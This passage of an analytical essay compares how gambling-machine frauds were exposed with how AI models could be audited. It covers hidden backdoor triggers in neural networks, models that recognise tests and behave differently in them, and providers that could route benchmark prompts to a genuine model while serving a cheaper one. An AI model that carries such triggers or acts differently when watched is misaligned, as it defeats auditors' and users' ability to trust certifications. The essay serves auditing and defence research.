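Harris was caught through a different scheme. By late 1994, he had written a program that could predict the results of some keno and poker machines without altering them. In keno, players pick numbers and win if enough of them come up. That December, he and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, won $10,000 from a keno machine in Las Vegas in less than five minutes. The next month, McNeal tried to collect a $100,000 keno prize at Bally's Park Place in Atlantic City. The casino became suspicious and called in state investigators, who arrested him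 before he received the money. The New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's *Exclusion List* records that both men faced charges of attempted theft, conspiracy and computer theft.

The dates in Las Vegas Sun's *Harris chronology* show how much the discovery of the slot machine scheme depended on that claim. Police arrested Harris over the keno prize on 15 January 1995. The Control Board sent prosecutors the details of his slot machine scheme in October, and he was arrested on those charges in December. Prosecutors calculated from the tax forms of Harris and his companions that the slot machines had paid out at least $42,000 in rigged jackpots, but the total may never be known.

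### Generators that players could predict

A player can beat a random number generator that nobody has altered. In April 1994, Daniel Corriveau, a computer consultant, won a $200,000 keno jackpot twice in a row at Montreal's casino. According to the Toronto Star's *'Computer nerd' outsmarts casino* (1994), the casino shut the game down, withheld the money and began an investigation. The consecutive wins exposed a fault, usually explained as the game restarting from the same seed and so repeating its numbers. Modern seeding rules forbid this.

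A group based in St. Petersburg made a business of predicting slot machine results. Russia outlawed most gambling in 2009, and Riverfront Times' *How St. Louis Casinos Busted a Russian Crime Ring Targeting Slot Machines* reports that casinos there sold off thousands of slot machines cheaply. The group obtained an Aristocrat Mark VI and worked out how its random number generator behaved. Schneier (2017), in *Predicting a Slot Machine's PRNG*, describes the same technique being used on machines made by the Austrian company Novomatic. A player filmed about two dozen spins on a phone and sent the video to Russia, where technicians used it to calculate the machine's pattern. The player could then bet at the right moments.

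Checks on the machines' hardware and files would have found nothing wrong. Aspen Public Radio (2017) describes a casino employee who could see only that a suspicious player kept one hand in a satchel while he pressed the button. The fraud in St. Louis first showed up in the casino's accounts, where some machines had paid out more than they had taken in.

The length of the accounting period can affect whether an operator detects this kind of cheating. Suppose the Gambling Commission's example game has 4,000 plays a day. If a cheat makes 1,000 of one day's plays and gets back twice what he stakes, that day's RTP rises by 27 percentage points, well beyond the daily tolerance of about 17 points. Over a 30-day window, the same theft raises RTP by only 0.9 points, which is within the tolerance of 3.2. An operator that checked only monthly figures would probably miss it.

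### Retailers in Ontario who won too often

In Ontario, the fraud happened after the draw. Many customers relied on shop clerks to tell them whether their tickets had won, and some clerks kept the winning tickets for themselves. Customers could lose their prizes this way even if the lottery's generators and balls were perfectly random.

In July 2001, an elderly man named Bob Edmonds took two lottery tickets to his local shop (Rosenthal, 2015). The clerk gave him the free ticket that one of them had won, but he left without learning that the other had won $250,000. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation later investigated and asked Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, whether retailers were winning more often than they should.

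Rosenthal estimated that retailers should have won about 57 major prizes over roughly seven years, given their number and how much they played, but they had won about 200. If wins follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, the chance of 200 or more when the average is 57 is less than 1 in 10^48.

That tiny probability depends on the estimate of how many tickets retailers bought, which could be too low because people who sell lottery tickets all day may buy a lot of them. But retailers would have had to buy about three and a half times as many as Rosenthal assumed to make 200 wins the expected result. If they had bought three times as many, the chance of 200 or more wins would still be less than 2 percent. The analysis gave the authorities a strong reason to investigate, but it could not identify which retailers had stolen tickets, since many of the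 200 wins were presumably honest.

The Ontario lottery retailer scandal led to the firing of two chief executives, several criminal charges and more than $20 million in payouts (Rosenthal, 2013, *Statistics and the Ontario Lottery Retailer Scandal*).

### What exposed each case

| Case | What went wrong | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tipton, several US states, 2005–2011 | Altered library file in the draw computers | An anonymous claim and a video of the buyer, then a search of past winners |
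| Pennsylvania, 1980 | Weighted balls | Betting patterns, bookmakers who refused to pay, and a bar owner's tip |
| Harris, Nevada and New Jersey, early 1990s | Altered slot machines and predicted keno draws | A suspicious $100,000 keno claim |
| Montreal, 1994 | Repeated keno numbers | Two jackpots in a row for one player |
| Slot machines in St. Louis and elsewhere, 2010s | Predicted generators | Casino accounts and unusual behaviour by players |
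| Ontario, 2000s | Clerks who kept customers' winning tickets | A customer's case, journalists, and a count of retailers' wins |

A standard randomness test on the outputs exposed none of the six cases. Statistics did help in several, but investigators and accountants used them to analyze records of bets, payouts and winners. These records were useful because a gambling cheat normally has to place a bet and collect money, often under a real name. Someone who tampered with a language model might never need to do either. For instance, a company that secretly made its model recommend its own products would profit without anyone claiming a prize. An AI auditor would need other records, such as user complaints and logs of who changed the system.

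The six cases leave out frauds that were never discovered, so they are not a random sample. Tipton told investigators that if he had passed his method to organised criminals, "nobody would know". His brother's 2005 win in Colorado almost went undetected. The FBI looked into it in 2006 because the brother had large amounts of cash, but accepted his explanation and closed the case. Schemes that used strangers to claim modest prizes would be much harder to find, so prize claims and personal connections are probably less reliable warning signs than the table suggests.

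The selection of cases also makes laboratory testing look less effective than it is. If a randomness test stops a biased machine before it reaches a casino, there is no theft and usually no news story. People who know that a laboratory will count digits also have a reason to design frauds that don't change the counts. Even if the six cases were a random sample of exposed frauds, the fact that randomness tests caught none of them would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with such tests catching up to 39 percent of exposed frauds.

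## Faults that output tests cannot find, and the inspections that cover them

A statistical test bounds a system's behaviour only on the inputs and conditions that the auditor samples. A *trigger* is a condition under which the system departs from its normal output distribution. If a trigger lies outside the sampled inputs and conditions, the test cannot reveal it, however large the sample. The date and time conditions in Tipton's lottery code were such a trigger.

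Suppose that two models each give a dangerous answer to one prompt in a billion. The first does so at random, and the second does so whenever a prompt contains a certain code. An auditor who samples 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a dangerous answer from each model. If none appears, both models get the same certificate, and ordinary users will find them equally safe. But someone who knows the code can make the second model fail every time. The certificate is still correct, because it covers only the distribution of prompts that the auditor sampled from.

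A deliberate trigger could be far rarer. If it were a code of 12 lower-case letters, there would be about 95 quadrillion possibilities, and an auditor who tried a billion a day would need about 130,000 years on average to find the right one. The trigger could also be a date or a particular customer's account, in which case the wording of the test prompts would make no difference.

### Planted triggers that no efficient test can find

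*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company secretly sells applicants advice on how to change a few digits of their application so that the model approves it. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds it accurate.

The company can hide this trigger with a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company adds a signature checker that treats some digits of the application as a message and others as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan; otherwise it answers as the original model would. At a common security level, forging a signature would take about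 3 × 10^38 steps, so even an auditor who could query the original and altered models side by side could not feasibly find an application on which they differ.

This construction works for any classifier, but the proof covers only auditors who cannot look inside the model. A second result covers auditors who can see all the weights and training data. In this case, the company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. The proofs apply to two simple kinds of network and assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

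*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the second result to a class of deep networks. An auditor with unlimited computing power and all the weights could do only slightly better than guess whether one of these networks contains the trigger. The first layer of these networks must consist of fixed random numbers, whereas developers normally train that layer in language models. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can fool the model at least as well as the person who planted the trigger. They say that a 2024 method, which covers some language models, is far from practical.

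Some planted triggers are easier to uncover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only add labelled examples to the training data. If training on those examples teaches the model a secret rule, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples of the rule can repeat the training and recover it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every effective trigger could be reconstructed. However, the defender must first obtain the examples, so this may help more in investigating an attack than in certifying a model beforehand. The result also does not cover attackers who write the rule directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training.

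An operator can sometimes remove a trigger without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs. To compute 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, then for the sum of the two results. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time, and the majority answer from 101 such attempts is right about 99 percent of the time. The method works because addition's simple structure lets the user replace one question with random ones. The paper extends it to other tasks with simple mathematical structure, but nobody has shown that requests to a chatbot can be broken up this way.

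Prevention may be more practical than detection if the supplier only provides computing power. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the supplier ran the agreed training method. The random numbers could come from a public beacon, as could an audit's seed. This approach would cost considerably more than ordinary training and is much harder to apply when the supplier also designs the training method, as AI developers do.

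### Models and providers that recognise tests

A model can behave differently in a test even if no one planted a trigger. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from safety and ability tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Across random pairs of one test and one real conversation, the model rated the test as more likely to be a test 76 to 89 percent of the time. The newest model in each commercial family did best, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, so the newer models now in use can probably do this at least as well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activations of six models also differed between test prompts and real ones.

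A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Recognition could bias test results in either direction, since a model may also behave worse if it thinks its actions have no real consequences, as Li and colleagues note.

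If a model can detect tests, a certificate could greatly understate its failure rate. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 5 percent of certain requests when it classifies a conversation as real, and to none when it classifies it as a test. It classifies 90 percent of the auditor's conversations and 20 percent of real ones as tests. The failure rate is then 0.5 percent in the audit and 4 percent in use. An auditor who saw the expected ten failures in 2,000 conversations would report an upper bound of 0.85 percent, about a fifth of the rate in use.

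Providers can also tell tests from real use. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could compare incoming prompts with published benchmarks, then send the matches to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

Sampling ordinary traffic addresses both problems. As in a replay check, the provider would seal its conversation logs before a public beacon selected which ones the auditor would read, so neither the model nor the provider could treat those conversations differently. But the auditor would be reading private conversations, and users may rarely ask the questions that matter most. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous request, a sample of 2,000 has an 82 percent chance of including none.

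The auditor therefore still needs to write some prompts, and should send them through ordinary customer accounts. The auditor could use Li and colleagues' method to measure how well the model distinguishes these prompts from real ones, and report the result in the certificate. The real conversations should come from the same family of models, because Li and colleagues found that how much a transcript looked like a test depended partly on which model wrote it.

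### Checking what is running on the server

Comparing hashes reveals a change to the weights or configuration files, but not a trigger already in the certified copy. A customer who receives only a hash also cannot tell whether the server used those files.

Hardware attestation lets a customer check that a provider is running the approved software. The provider runs its software in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the server's administrators cannot read or change. The hardware computes a hash of the software and signs it, together with a fresh random number from the customer, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old signature. The customer then compares the hash with that of the approved software.

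*Attestable Audit* (2026) explains how to include a model with private weights. The server software, which anyone can read, hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed record. A certificate then links that hash to a test score. Providers have to build this step in, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) warns that not all of them do. Customers must also trust the hardware manufacturer.

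*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses that attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is harmless. Someone must also audit the source code, and the build must be reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same program. The build requirement resembles the compilation check in the 2026 draft of GLI-19. It works for the serving software, but rebuilding a large model's weights to check that they came from the stated training data is expensive.

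The slowdown seems acceptable. When Cai and colleagues served Llama 3 8B from a protected chip, it processed 15 percent fewer tokens per second with a single request, but less than 3 percent fewer with 64 requests at once. The first token arrived 9 to 16 percent later. They concluded that the main obstacle was persuading providers to adopt the technology.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Andrew Miller, 2026) describes cases in which attestation failed in practice. One provider, Phala, had a breach on a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another, NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code in November by exploiting a flaw in the attested software. A company that reviewed NEAR AI's software had noted in August that the vulnerable controls needed no password, but it missed the two steps the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's,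 also missed a weakness in the encryption of a third service, Venice. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025.

### Proving which model wrote an answer

A provider could also prove mathematically which weights produced an answer, without special hardware. In September 2026, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) listed such proofs among technologies that need roughly five to ten more years of research. Less than two months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a working prototype, FlashProve.

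The provider first commits to a set of weights, then produces a proof for each answer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives results for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds.

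FlashProve still uses about 72 times as much computing per GPU as ordinary serving, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. A provider could keep the added computing to 7 to 9 percent by proving a random sample of one answer in 1,000. As with replay, the provider would have to seal its answers before learning which to prove, and the proving software would have to reproduce honest answers exactly.

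The team has proved mathematically that its protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the proved protocol and the running code match. The protocol would also miss a trigger in the committed weights, because its proof would correctly confirm that the approved model gave the bad answer.

### Looking for who benefits

Investigators caught Tipton and Harris through prize claims, and some planted faults in AI models would leave similar records. In the 2024 paper on removing triggers, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a tax authority that uses a model to decide which returns a person should check. The model's supplier has hidden a trigger in it and charges tax evaders to make their returns pass.

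Sorting the returns by tax adviser might reveal this, although testing the model would not. Suppose that the model normally flags 5 percent of returns, and that one adviser's 250 clients have no flags at all. The chance of this happening by luck is 0.95^250, or about 1 in 370,000. Even if the authority checked 10,000 advisers with that many clients, the chance of finding such a record by luck would be less than 3 percent. The adviser might have an innocent explanation, such as unusually careful clients, so the result would justify an investigation rather than a penalty.

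The auditor could compare how often a shopping assistant recommends each brand against the operator's ownership records and advertising contracts. This requires access to commercial records, and it would miss people who benefit without being paid, such as an employee who made a model favour a political party.

### Separating those who build, certify and maintain

Tipton and Harris both abused the access their jobs gave them. An AI company can reduce similar risks by requiring two people to approve any change to the weights on its servers. The people who trained a model should not choose the audit's seed or decide which answers count as failures. These rules will not stop people who collude, and outside evaluators may still depend on the developer for access and income.

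Apple has built some of this separation into its hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company is extending its private AI service to Google's data centres. For components that could leak user data, the attestation must rest on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest manufacturer could not defeat it alone. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware and promises to publish all the software for inspection. Only Apple approves that software, but Apple (2026) has published a report on Ernst & Young's examination of some of the controls on the system that provisions its private-cloud servers.

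### What developers and laws require now

Few customers of the largest AI services can use hardware attestation to check which model answered. Ansari examined the services of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none offered attested inference through its API. Amazon, Google and OpenAI had tools for testing models but did not cryptographically sign the results. Anthropic and Google signed parts of a model's reasoning so that their own systems could detect changes to it.

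Some companies have gone further, mainly to protect customers' data. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how customers can confirm which code is running before they send anything. Cohere also plans to publish the full serving software for independent auditors, according to Kerner's *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026). Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. Google also has a private service, but *OpenPcc* (2026) describes that service's assurances as difficult to verify.

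The legal thresholds that Ansari reviewed concern training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a US reporting rule, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26. Neither threshold requires providers to show which model is answering customers. Ansari estimates that providers could comply with a requirement for attested inference within two to three years.

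### Does the comparison with gambling hold?

The comparison depends on five features of gambling machines, which AI systems share to very different degrees.

A slot machine has known odds, so a laboratory can compare its outputs with the design and calculate the probability of a jackpot. An auditor of an AI system can test its outputs against a limit or a reference model, but cannot calculate the probability of rare outcomes in the same way.

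Gambling machines also have *a small set of outcomes* that are easy to read, such as the number on a lottery ball. Sorting an AI model's answers into classes makes them countable, but the judge who sorts them can be wrong. The two people who labelled the coffee agent's conversations disagreed on several of them.

An audit can make its draws independent by giving each conversation a new session and its own seed. Draws in real use are not typically independent. For example, an attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again.

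The most serious difference is that a model's weights contain no readable code. A reviewer who read the code on Wisconsin's machines could have found the three conditions that Tipton wrote. But for some networks, there is proof that no inspection can distinguish a tampered copy from an untampered one. The software around a model is still readable, and a good review of it might have caught some of the faults that affected Claude in 2025 and 2026.

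Whether a regulator has access to a system depends on law rather than technology. Nevada's board can take gambling devices apart because the state has made this a condition of approval. A legislature could give an AI regulator similar powers. Cryptographic proofs might eventually let the regulator check a company's claims about its servers without holding the model's weights.

Critics of the comparison can argue that gambling laboratories rely mainly on methods that AI auditors lack. The laboratories enforce the strictest limits on bias by reading the algorithm, and they determine payouts by arithmetic. Output tests are a backup, and they exposed none of the six frauds in the previous section. An AI certificate based mainly on output tests would therefore rely on the weaker part of the process while benefiting from the reputation of the whole. The public might reasonably assume that someone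 had checked for hidden rules, even though nobody could have done so.

Defenders can reply that many gambling procedures do not depend on readable code. Regulators also certify roulette wheels, card shufflers and lottery ball machines, whose results nobody can calculate from a program. They test a large sample, approve only specific parts, supervise the draws and control later changes. Keeping approved copies, retesting after updates, investigating complaints and storing retired versions would all work for language models.

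The defenders are right about the procedures, most of which exist to establish which system is running and whether it has changed, but the example of mechanical devices does not answer the critics' valid point about hidden rules. An inspector can weigh lottery balls to check for tampering, but no equally reliable inspection exists for a language model's weights. An AI regulator could adopt nearly all of the casino's record-keeping and change control, but should not let a certificate imply that a model has no triggers.
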